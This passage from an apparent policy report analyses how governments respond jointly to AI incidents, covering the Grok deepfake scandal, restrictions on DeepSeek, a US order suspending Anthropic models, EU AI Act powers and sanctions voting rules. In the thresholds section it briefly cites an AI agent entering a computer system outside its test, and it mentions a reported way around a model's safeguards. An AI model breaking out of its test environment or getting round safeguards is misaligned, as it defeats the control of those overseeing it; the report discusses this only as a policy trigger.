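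About ten governments' reactions to one company cannot settle which explanation is right. Nor were the reactions independent, since Malaysia imposed its block a day after seeing Indonesia's. The case can still refute the idea that a clear and widely condemned harm always brings states together. Just Security calls it an easy case because no country's law protects child sexual abuse material, yet most governments acted alone. A single case cannot show how often incidents fail to bring states together. Parallel responses can also sometimes be nearly uniform, as when aviation regulators across the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in 2019.

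### Objections to relying on a crisis

Studies of crises tend to start with the ones that produced agreements. Suppose five of 100 serious incidents lead to international rules. Someone who starts with those five will find a crisis before each agreement and may conclude that crises lead to rules, although the other 95 did not. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including COVID-19, and they accept that climate change has not produced adequate commitments. But they chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of response and did not count the incidents that drew no response.

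In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down a group of gases called hydrofluorocarbons. A draft of the amendment had existed for years, and governments adopted it once their positions had moved close enough. This suggests that gradual political change can produce an agreement without a crisis.

Incidents can also lead to hasty or purely national measures. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was both, and it hurt allied users. Europe's reaction to Grok was slower, but Vergnolle asks whether passing another law was better than enforcing the existing one. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and in one of them it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission could have questioned these reports before the scandal.

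Nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the first day of the new ban, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national authorities that the AI Act requires, 15 months after the deadline. Politicians can announce new rules while public attention is high, but building an enforcement office takes longer.

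Waiting may also leave governments unable to act at all. Barnett (2026) argues this in *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI development. The paper considers a possible agreement in which states ban the training of AI models above a set amount of computing, move AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. It lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement harder or impossible, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

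The argument depends on a difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but running the finished model takes only a few. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable hard drive, and nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor far more computers.

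Training is also becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would need about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years at the lower rate, and less than 10<sup>23</sup> at the higher one. A limit on training operations that looks strict now could therefore soon allow models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

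Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. But the same uncertainty means nobody can show how soon it will be too late to act. The argument for acting early also applies much better to some incidents than to others. Regulators can still fine X a year after the Grok scandal, although the delay has harmed more people. They could not recall a dangerous model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

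Barnett warns that societies may come to depend on AI so heavily that restricting it becomes politically difficult. This applies directly to host states, even though they could not build Barnett's system without the United States and China. In the four-state example, an incident that doubled the value of success brought D in because D's gain of 50 exceeded its cost of 40. If D's hospitals and ministries had meanwhile adopted the developer's model and D's cost had risen to 60, the same incident would not have brought D in.

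### Preparing texts and powers in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues answer these objections by proposing that governments do most of the work before a disaster, so that they can use a brief period of willingness and have less reason to improvise. The Chatham House recommendations include draft agreements that governments keep ready, as they did with the amendment on hydrofluorocarbons. Governments should fix the main obligations, the means of carrying them out and the technical language at the start. They should put the rest in separate parts, so that they can adopt the ones that fit the incident. Existing authorities should enforce the agreement where possible, because new ones take time to set up.

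If a draft cut the negotiations in the example above from ten weeks to four, D would still be willing to sign. But the recommendations would put off decisions on enforcement and cost sharing until governments formally approve the agreement. Those are the questions states are most likely to fight over, so a draft that omits them may save less time than hoped.

Each government would also need powers of its own. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. They would let officials demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on a system and contact other governments through agreed channels. Courts and transparency rules would limit their use. With such powers, Britain could have ordered a short suspension of Grok's image editing while Ofcom investigated.

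Just Security proposes a quicker arrangement among national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. They would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Separate notification agreements between governments would set a minimum response that every member could carry out under its existing laws. The proposal needs no new treaty organisation, and according to Just Security, governments could activate the agreements within months. The proposal would also include China, which would make the network more useful but probably make agreement harder.

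Under Barnett's preparations for larger risks, governments would record where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and require developers to report dangerous abilities and incidents. Most host states have little control over chip production, but they could require reports from developers that sell to them.

Preparation cannot create the political will to act. Chatham House accepts that governments might not use an agreement they had prepared. A state that would not join measures today has little reason to promise to join them automatically later. Before any incident, D would reject an automatic ban, but it might accept a milder automatic step and leave the ban for a later decision.

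### What a usable threshold contains

A threshold is the condition that sets off a prepared response. For example, regulators score large banks on their importance to the world economy, and a bank that scores above a set level automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. AI policy has mostly produced red lines, which define unacceptable outcomes. In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for international red lines on AI, including in child safety. Governments could all support a red line against child abuse images and still disagree about whether a developer had crossed it.

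A usable threshold would describe an event that someone can count or verify. It would name the body that decides whether the event has happened, set a deadline for the decision and list the evidence the body may use. That list should include outside evidence, so that a developer could not block a decision by withholding its records. The text would also specify what members must do first and when that duty ends.

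For a case like Grok, the condition might be that a service produces more than 10,000 sexualised images a day of real people without their consent, with victims in at least three member states. An analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in the day. Even if only a tenth met the definition, Grok would have passed the 10,000 threshold. A panel of national regulators with two days to check the count could have confirmed this by 8 January. Members would then have ordered the company to preserve its records, sent it the same questions and demanded that it suspend image editing of real people for 30 days. The duty would end after the 30 days unless members renewed it, and a separate clause could set the conditions for restoring the feature.

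This would have saved only a few days, because several governments contacted X in the first week anyway. The larger gain would have come from the governments making the same demand at the same time. The company could still have suspended the feature only in member states, but it would have found it harder to negotiate a different remedy with each of them.

Thresholds for risk are harder to write because governments need to act before the harm occurs. Barnett warns that tests often miss important abilities and that officials cannot easily translate a test score into a level of danger. Near misses may be easier to define. For instance, a threshold could apply whenever an AI agent enters a computer system outside its test, as happened in the summer of 2026, even if it does no damage.

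The more members would lose by acting on a false alarm, the more certain they should be before they act. Suppose a state would lose 18 units by failing to act on a real incident and 2 by acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the incident is real is above 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 10%. If the first step were a ban that would lose the state 40 units in a false alarm, the state would need to be 69% sure. Members that want to act before the evidence is complete should therefore choose a mild first step.

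## Choosing measures and comparing their costs

Even when governments agree on the facts of an incident, their choice of response affects which states will join, because each measure divides the harm differently among the developer, the acting state and its partners. For example, blocking a popular model hurts a state's own companies, while limiting investment mostly hurts states with money to invest.

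### Nine measures compared

The speeds and costs below are typical values, and a country's own law can change them considerably.

| Measure | Legal power needed | Speed | Cost to the developer | Cost to the acting state, and how it is spread | Ease of reversal | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | A regulator's ordinary authority | Days to weeks | Bad publicity | Almost none for any signatory | Nothing to reverse | 61 privacy authorities on Grok, 2026 |
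| Fine | A law with a duty and a penalty | Months to years | Up to a legal maximum | Legal costs and possible retaliation, mostly for the state that imposes it | Easy, by repayment after an appeal | EU fine on X, 2025 |
| Order to change or withdraw a model | AI or product law; export controls in the home state | Hours to years | Engineering work, or all sales of the model | Users lose the model; a home state's order can also cut off users abroad | Easy if the developer keeps the model | US order to Anthropic, 2026 |
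| Blocking | Power over internet providers, sometimes through a court | Days to months | All sales in that state | Users lose the service; heaviest where they depend on it most | Easy, within days | Grok in Indonesia, 2026 |
| Removal from app stores | An order that binds the stores, or the developer's consent | Days to months | New users | Small in most states | Easy | DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 |
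| Exclusion from public contracts | The government's power as a buyer | Days | Government sales | Agencies pay to switch; heaviest where public services use the model | Easy at first, harder once agencies have switched | DeepSeek in Australia, 2025 |
| Limits on investment | Investment or sanctions law | Weeks to months | More expensive capital | Funds and savers lose gains, mainly in a few investor states | Easy for new purchases, hard for forced sales | SenseTime, 2021 |
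| Denial of chips or cloud services | Export-control law | Days for cloud services, months for chips | Possibly the ability to train new models | Suppliers lose sales, in very few states | Easy in law, but the developer may have found other suppliers | US controls on chips for China |
| Sanctions on the firm or its officers | Sanctions law | Days | Payments and customers for a firm; assets and travel for officers | Local customers lose the service if the firm is the target | Easy in law, often slow in practice | Kaspersky's executives, 2024 |

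How quickly a government can act depends mostly on whom it has to instruct. It can tell its own staff to stop using a product within a day. Proving that a developer broke the law takes much longer, as the Commission's two-year case against X shows. Even a joint statement can be slow. The privacy authorities published theirs almost eight weeks after the surge in Grok's images began. Signing it required little of them, so the company could infer little about what they would do next. But signatories can use a statement to agree on one demand, which they can later back with stronger measures.

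A measure that lasts until the developer complies, such as blocking its product, also creates a different incentive from a one-time fine. A blocked developer loses sales every week until it complies, whereas a developer that has paid a fine saves nothing by changing its product unless it expects another.

States can compare measures by dividing the developer's loss from each one by the acting state's total cost, including expected retaliation.

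| Measure | Developer's loss | State's own loss | Expected retaliation | Developer's loss per unit of cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 100 | 5 | 70 | 1.3 |
| End of government purchases | 50 | 20 | 10 | 1.7 |
| National block | 200 | 400 | 100 | 0.4 |

Without retaliation, the fine would be by far the cheapest way to hurt the developer, doing 20 units of damage for each unit it costs the state. With retaliation, ending government purchases is slightly cheaper for the damage it does. But if the developer will give way only after losing 120 units, neither measure is enough alone. Together they cost the developer 150 units and the state 105, whereas the block would cost the state 500.

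### The EU's powers since August 2026

Of the host jurisdictions, the EU has the broadest powers designed for general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and to require developers to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

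The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers if these discussions do not settle a case. A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases, where companies can settle without a formal finding that they broke the law. Settling this way would probably fix a product sooner, but it might leave other governments without a finding to use in their own cases.

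The European Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer its questions, which is much easier to prove than a failure to manage risk, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The EU's powers are weaker over models that were on the market before August 2025, because these have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports.

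Even the maximum fine would be small for the largest developers. The Act bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine on Anthropic in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, or 3% of its 2025 sales. A fine in 2027 could be much larger, since 3% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 alone is $489 million. But $489 million is less than half a percent of the cash and investments Anthropic held in June.

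Losing the European market could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. Suppose EU customers provide 15% of its revenue. If it had to withdraw all its models, its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after about ten weeks. If it had to withdraw only one, the loss would be smaller because many customers might move to its other models. Unlike a fine, withdrawal would also deprive European businesses of a product they had chosen. The Commission therefore has good reason to use withdrawal mainly as a threat, unless the model is too dangerous to leave on sale.

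### How governments restricted DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Several governments restricted it over the next five months, which allows a comparison of different measures against the same company.

| State | Date in 2025 | Measure and scope | Grounds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
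| Italy | 30 January | Privacy authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about personal data | To last until DeepSeek fixes the problems |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Restriction on use by government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data leaks and transmission abroad | Listed as in force |
| Australia | 4 February | Ban on access, use and installation on government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk | Still listed in August 2026 |
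| South Korea | 15 February | DeepSeek suspended new downloads; existing users could continue | Breaches of privacy law | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June | Berlin's privacy commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfer of data to China | Both companies refused to block it; the commissioner planned a complaint |

Taiwan and Australia acted quickly against DeepSeek because they were mainly giving instructions to public bodies. *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes the measure as a warning that advises restrictions. However, the Taipei Times (2025) reported a ban on public employees using DeepSeek, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* lists an order in force. Australia's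 direction was clearly binding. It covered politicians and their staff as well as public servants, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, and the Australian Government still listed it eighteen months later. Texas banned the app from state government devices at about the same time, according to OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). These measures protected government data but probably cost DeepSeek little, because its app was free and most of its users were not officials.

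Italy tried to protect the whole public. Its privacy authority, the Garante (2025), restricted DeepSeek by order after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025), so the order did not cause its removal. The restriction lasts until the company resolves the authority's concerns (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*).

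A different Italian authority got more cooperation. On 30 April 2026, the competition and consumer regulator closed a case over false or misleading chatbot answers after DeepSeek made binding commitments to inform users better about the risk of such answers, according to Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026). DeepSeek may have found it easier to add a warning than to change how it handles data. The regulator also accepted commitments from a French company and a Turkish company in similar cases, which makes it harder to argue that it singled out a Chinese firm.

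South Korea is the clearest example of a restriction followed by a change in the app. The Korea Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily after acknowledging that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek then published a revised privacy policy in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations. Downloads resumed after about ten weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The suspension hurt DeepSeek by stopping its growth, but Koreans who already had the app could keep using it.

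A regulator that relies on app stores can be refused, as happened in Germany. Berlin's commissioner asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to make its data transfers lawful or withdraw the app, and turned to Apple and Google when it refused, according to a press release by the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025). Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* reports that the commissioner did not impose a fine because there was no way to enforce it in China. The two American companies rejected the request. The commissioner's *Jahresbericht 2025* says the next steps were a complaint to the companies and possibly an out-of-court dispute procedure.

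The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Berlin used the wrong legal procedure, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. He argues that a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act only informs a platform of an alleged violation, whereas an order under Article 9 would bind it and allow an appeal. A coalition that wants an app removed should therefore check that at least some members can issue a binding order to the stores. Christakis also doubts the alleged violation, because under European guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not legally "transferring" it, though it may be breaking other privacy rules.

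National privacy regulators had begun cooperating over DeepSeek, and South Korea's regulator planned to build on this at a Global Privacy Assembly meeting in Seoul that September, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*. But the regulators did not agree on measures or a common demand, so they acted in parallel rather than jointly. Restricting DeepSeek was also commercially easy, because it was new and its users could switch to American chatbots. Governments would find it harder to restrict OpenAI in the same way.

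### What a home state can do alone

The US order that made Anthropic switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 took effect within hours. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and announced the shutdown the same day. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department based the controls on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used these powers to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

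The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but the models were already off. A home state can get the result it wants for weeks using a power that a court might later reject, because the developer is likely to obey before the court rules.

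Other governments had little evidence to judge the order by. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the US government had not published its order or its reasons. The article also notes speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply-chain risk in February. A partner government asked to support such an order would have to trust Washington's motives as well as its technical judgement.

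Much of the harm fell on foreign users. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model, companies testing it and researchers studying it (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access weakened allies' cyber capabilities. According to The Decoder, the European Commission warned that such measures must not be discriminatory, but the Commission had no power to restore access.

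Some American users got access back first. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Foreign customers had to wait until July for Fable 5.

The order did win changes from the developer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the US government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises. The published terms include no commitments to the allied governments whose citizens had lost access. If a home state wanted partners to support a similar order, it could offer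 them the same reports and exempt their hospitals and security agencies from the start.

The order may harm the United States more later than it did in June. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, similarly says in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) that acting alone may increase American leverage for now but encourage allies to depend less on American AI. Replacing American AI would be slow, since EU figures cited by Nolan show that the bloc gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders.

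### Capital, chips and personal sanctions

Governments have used investment limits, chip controls and sanctions mostly against technology companies from rival states. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition, just before its stock-market listing in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the listing but completed it later that month with other investors. Investment limits are weak when others can provide the money. The states that would have to give up the most, such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, already own stakes in the developers they would be restricting.

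Chips are harder to replace. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department regularly uses letters like the one it sent Anthropic to control exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. But a developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter system, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and limit training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The proposal is meant to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and a coalition that wants one product fixed would not need to go so far. But it shows how closely governments might have to watch the chip market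 to keep a determined developer out of it.

Cutting off cloud services works faster because the provider can close an account. But few host states could do this to a large American developer, since its main cloud providers are also American. A state that hosts one of the developer's data centres could order the centre to shut, but other customers might also lose service.

Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans among the ways to enforce their agreement. Sanctions on a firm would stop local customers from paying it, so they would hurt the acting state at least as much as a block. Sanctions on the firm's officers do much less commercial harm. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales in the United States of software from Kaspersky, a Russian security software company. The next day the Treasury froze any American assets of twelve Kaspersky executives, but did not sanction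 the company or its chief executive. Australia removed the software from its government systems eight months later.

Personal sanctions can strain diplomatic relations in ways that sales figures do not measure. An American government would probably treat a travel ban on the head of OpenAI as a hostile act, even if the ban cost OpenAI nothing. Personal sanctions suit deliberate misconduct better than accidents, because the government imposing them has to explain what the officer did wrong.

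### One measure for all, or a package

Members of a coalition can all take the same measure, or agree on a package in which each state takes the measure that costs it least. For example, the EU might order changes to a model, Japan might stop buying it for government use, and Singapore might withhold new investment from its developer.

A uniform measure is easier to check, because everyone can see whether a member has blocked a model or stopped buying it. The developer faces the same pressure everywhere and has less chance to play members off against one another. The home state also has less reason to single out one member for punishment.

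But the same measure can cost one state far more than another. In the four-state example, the strict measure costs A only 2 and D 40, even before retaliation. Many governments also lack the necessary powers. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their own findings. A government that relies on such a body would probably struggle to order a foreign developer to withdraw a model. A coalition that insists on the same measure for every member may be limited to what all of them can already do, such as issuing a statement or changing their purchasing rules.

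A package of measures avoids much of this difficulty. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies responsible for AI had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Privacy, consumer and purchasing authorities could each use powers they already understand.

In the four-state example, the strict measure had a 40% chance of success without D, and the milder one, ending government purchases, had a 52% chance with all four states. A package combining the two would have a 60% chance. A, B and C would keep the strict measure, adding 10, 10 and 20 percentage points to the chance of success, and D would end government purchases, adding another 20. Every state's gains would still exceed its costs, but D's by only 2 and C's by only 5, so a small new threat from the home state could make either of them leave.

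A uniform measure is failing when members keep asking for exemptions, or when negotiators weaken the text until the most dependent state accepts it. Some exemptions may be worth granting, like those the EU gave Belgian diamonds and Italian luxury goods in 2022, but each one gives other governments a reason to ask for their own. Members may also adopt the measure and then not enforce it, which is harder to spot.

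The danger with a package is that every state will choose a measure that costs it nothing. Taiwan, for example, could offer its existing ban on government agencies using DeepSeek. A package is failing when most of the contributions are measures that states were already taking, or when the developer satisfies one government and ignores the rest. To guard against this, members could estimate what each contribution would cost the developer and set a minimum, counting only losses that the agreement adds.

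Even with a good package of measures, states need to agree on what they want the developer to change. The governments that restricted DeepSeek used varied measures but wanted different things, so no single change by the company could have ended all the restrictions. A new privacy policy helped to restore downloads in South Korea, but it could not have satisfied Australia, which worried that the company might have to hand over data outside normal legal procedures.

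The choice also depends on the risk of backfilling, where other suppliers provide what one member withholds. This makes measures against a developer's supplies much easier to undo than measures against its sales, so nearly all the important suppliers need to take the same step. Members have much more freedom to choose among measures against sales. If Britain fines a developer, for example, Canada can end government purchases instead without weakening the fine.

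## Reaching a decision and sharing the cost

The voting rule for adopting joint measures affects whose commercial exposure matters. A veto lets the most exposed state demand an exemption. If one member decides for the rest, that member's exposure matters most. The EU uses three different procedures for cases that may involve foreign companies.

| Procedure | Who decides | Whose exposure matters most | How other states can change the result |
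|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-policy sanctions | All 27 governments, unanimously | Any government with a large stake in one item | Bargain with the objector or drop the item |
| Data protection | The authority where the company has its main EU base | That authority's state | Object, and take the dispute to a board of all the authorities |
| AI Act rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission | The EU as a whole | Ask the Commission to act, or lobby it |

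### Unanimity and the Russia sanctions

EU sanctions start with a decision that every member government must support. The regulation that then puts the economic measures into effect needs only a qualified majority, as Portal Obronny's *22. pakiet unijnych sankcji wobec Moskwy* explains.

The European Commission proposed its 21st package of sanctions against Russia on 9 June 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *EU Unveils 21st Russia Sanctions Package Targeting Shadow Fleet, Banks, LNG Tankers*). Governments adopted a weaker version on 23 July. The hardest dispute was over liquefied natural gas (LNG). The EU had already agreed to a ban that would have stopped European ships from carrying Russian LNG to any country from January 2027. Greece, which has the world's largest merchant fleet, refused to approve the new package unless other governments reopened that ban. *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks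 in EU front versus Russia* (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Greek government and the shipping company Dynagas lobbied with nearly identical arguments.

According to Euronext, Greece argued that non-European ships would take over the business (the backfilling problem) and Russia would lose no revenue. But OSW's *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (2026) points out that Dynagas supplies seven carriers able to cross Arctic ice all year, and that Russia's Yamal gas project would have had to cut production without them. Greece may be right about the long run, but Russia could not have replaced those ships quickly. The conflict in the Middle East had also raised gas prices, so other governments had their own reasons not to reduce the world's supply.

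Greece was not the only state to win a concession.

| State | What it wanted to protect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Shipping of Russian LNG | One-year exemption for deliveries outside the EU |
| Germany and Portugal | Industries that use Russian cod and pollock | Governments dropped the restrictions on fish |
| Austria | Raiffeisen Bank International, which had lost €2.1 billion in Russia | Promise to find a solution later |
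| Bulgaria | The head of the Russian Orthodox Church and the founder of the oil company Lukoil | Governments left both off the sanctions list |

Germany's economy is about 17 times the size of Greece's, but under unanimity either country could block the package. One company's business was enough to change the policy of 27 states. Under a qualified majority, which requires 55% of the members with 65% of the EU's population, Greece could not have blocked the package alone.

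Despite the veto, the package added 218 people and organisations to the sanctions list, the most since the war began, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Governments also banned some imports of Russian metal ores, which had already fallen from €285 million a year before the invasion to €60 million in 2025. Bans like this are easier to agree on because companies have already given up most of the trade.

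A government can also use its veto because of an unrelated dispute. In February 2026, Hungary and Slovakia blocked the EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia over oil deliveries that they accused Ukraine of disrupting, according to Insurance Journal's *EU’s Russia Sanctions Hit Roadblock Put Up by Hungary, Slovakia* (2026). Liboreiro's *EU agrees fresh sanctions on Russia* (2026) reports that they gave way in April, after the oil pipeline was repaired.

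Records of past vetoes may not reveal every objector. Hungary's former prime minister Viktor Orbán obstructed sanctions so often that other governments could stay quiet and let him take the blame. OSW thinks his departure forced them to defend their interests openly. Other disputes never reach the negotiations because officials leave the contested item out of the proposal. The Commission's 22nd sanctions package, proposed on 23 November, omits Russia's nuclear sector, which is linked to projects in Hungary and Germany, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine government welcomes newly proposed EU sanctions package*. The Commission may have wanted to avoid another veto.

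If the EU used this procedure against an American AI developer, any single state where the developer had offices, such as Ireland, could block the measures. The Russian case may exaggerate this difficulty, because after 20 packages most of the remaining targets were ones that some member wanted to protect. A first package against a developer would have easier targets. But the EU was sanctioning Russia over a war in Europe, which gave governments much more reason to accept losses than most AI incidents would.

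### Ireland and data protection

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the state where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. For Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so Italy could block ChatGPT on its own in March 2023 and later act against DeepSeek. OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data in February 2024, and the Irish authority now leads its cross-border cases. A developer can therefore influence which state regulates it by choosing where to base its European headquarters.

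Ireland has unusually strong ties to the companies it oversees. Corporation tax brought in €23.8 billion in 2023, over a quarter of the state's tax revenue, and ten corporate groups paid about half of it, according to Ireland's Revenue Commissioners. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland estimates that US companies in all industries employ about 210,000 people there. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court and lost in 2024.

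The Irish authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to challenge it with a reasoned objection. If the Irish authority rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities vote. The Board needs a two-thirds majority at first, but a simple majority is enough if it misses its deadline. The Irish authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling. The Board overruled parts of the Irish draft in each of the following cases.

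| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Fine of €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021 | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's legal basis for advertising, January 2023 | Fine of €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | Order to suspend transfers, without a fine | Suspension and a €1.2 billion fine |

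Critics see these increases as evidence that Ireland goes easy on companies it depends on. The pattern is consistent with that, but there are other explanations, including workload. The Irish authority handles a large share of Europe's biggest cases because so many companies have their headquarters in Ireland. The same companies provide the tax revenue, so we cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effect of having too many cases using Ireland's record alone. The two are also not fully independent, because the government sets the authority's budget and could protect companies by keeping their regulator small. However, the budget rose from under €2 million in 2014 to more than €25 million in 2023, which is not what we would expect from a government trying to do that.

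Procedure also caused delays. Facebook challenged the inquiry into its data transfers in the Irish courts in 2020, and the authority waited until May 2021 for a ruling. In the advertising case, the Board rejected the Irish draft's legal conclusion that Facebook could rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. In the transfers case, the authority argued that a fine was unnecessary on top of the suspension, itself a severe measure.

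Luxembourg is a useful comparison because Amazon has its European headquarters there and is one of the country's largest employers. Its data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, a record at the time. Ireland has also become stricter, or at least its decisions are disputed less often. In August 2024 it took X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. Later that year it fined LinkedIn €310 million, and no other authority objected. Commercial exposure does not prevent strong enforcement, though it may still affect which cases an authority opens and how quickly it finishes them. A better test would compare several lead authorities' draft decisions in similar cases, for companies that matter a lot to their economies and companies that don't.

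Whatever the cause, the Board's power to overrule Ireland greatly increased the penalties. It did less to reduce delay, because other authorities could object only once Ireland had issued a draft decision. In an emergency, however, they can act in their own territory for up to three months. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used this power against Meta's personalised advertising in July 2023, and in October the Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. A coalition that lets one member lead could copy both the power to overrule and the emergency power. It could also set a deadline for the first draft, so that the lead state can't protect a developer by doing nothing.

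### The Commission and the AI Act

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. National authorities can ask it to act, but neither they nor the government of the state where the developer has its European office can veto a fine. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, can decide by simple majority, and EU law forbids them to take instructions from their governments. The proceedings that the Commission was reportedly planning against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 would not need Ireland's approval.

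This procedure makes it harder for one exposed state to protect a developer, but it makes the EU's overall exposure matter more, because the Commission also negotiates trade agreements for all 27 members. If the US government threatened tariffs on European cars over an AI case, the Commission would have to handle both disputes. A privacy authority in Dublin or Oslo has no trade policy to protect. Governments can also lobby the Commission in private, where their objections are harder to see than a veto.

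Centralised enforcement works in the EU because members have given the Commission legal powers and accepted its decisions as binding. Britain, Canada and Japan have no comparable arrangement with the EU or one another. A wider coalition would therefore probably begin by requiring near-unanimity, since each government could refuse to take part. Its members could still agree in advance to decide smaller questions, such as whether a developer has complied, by majority vote.

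### What joint sanctions cost each member

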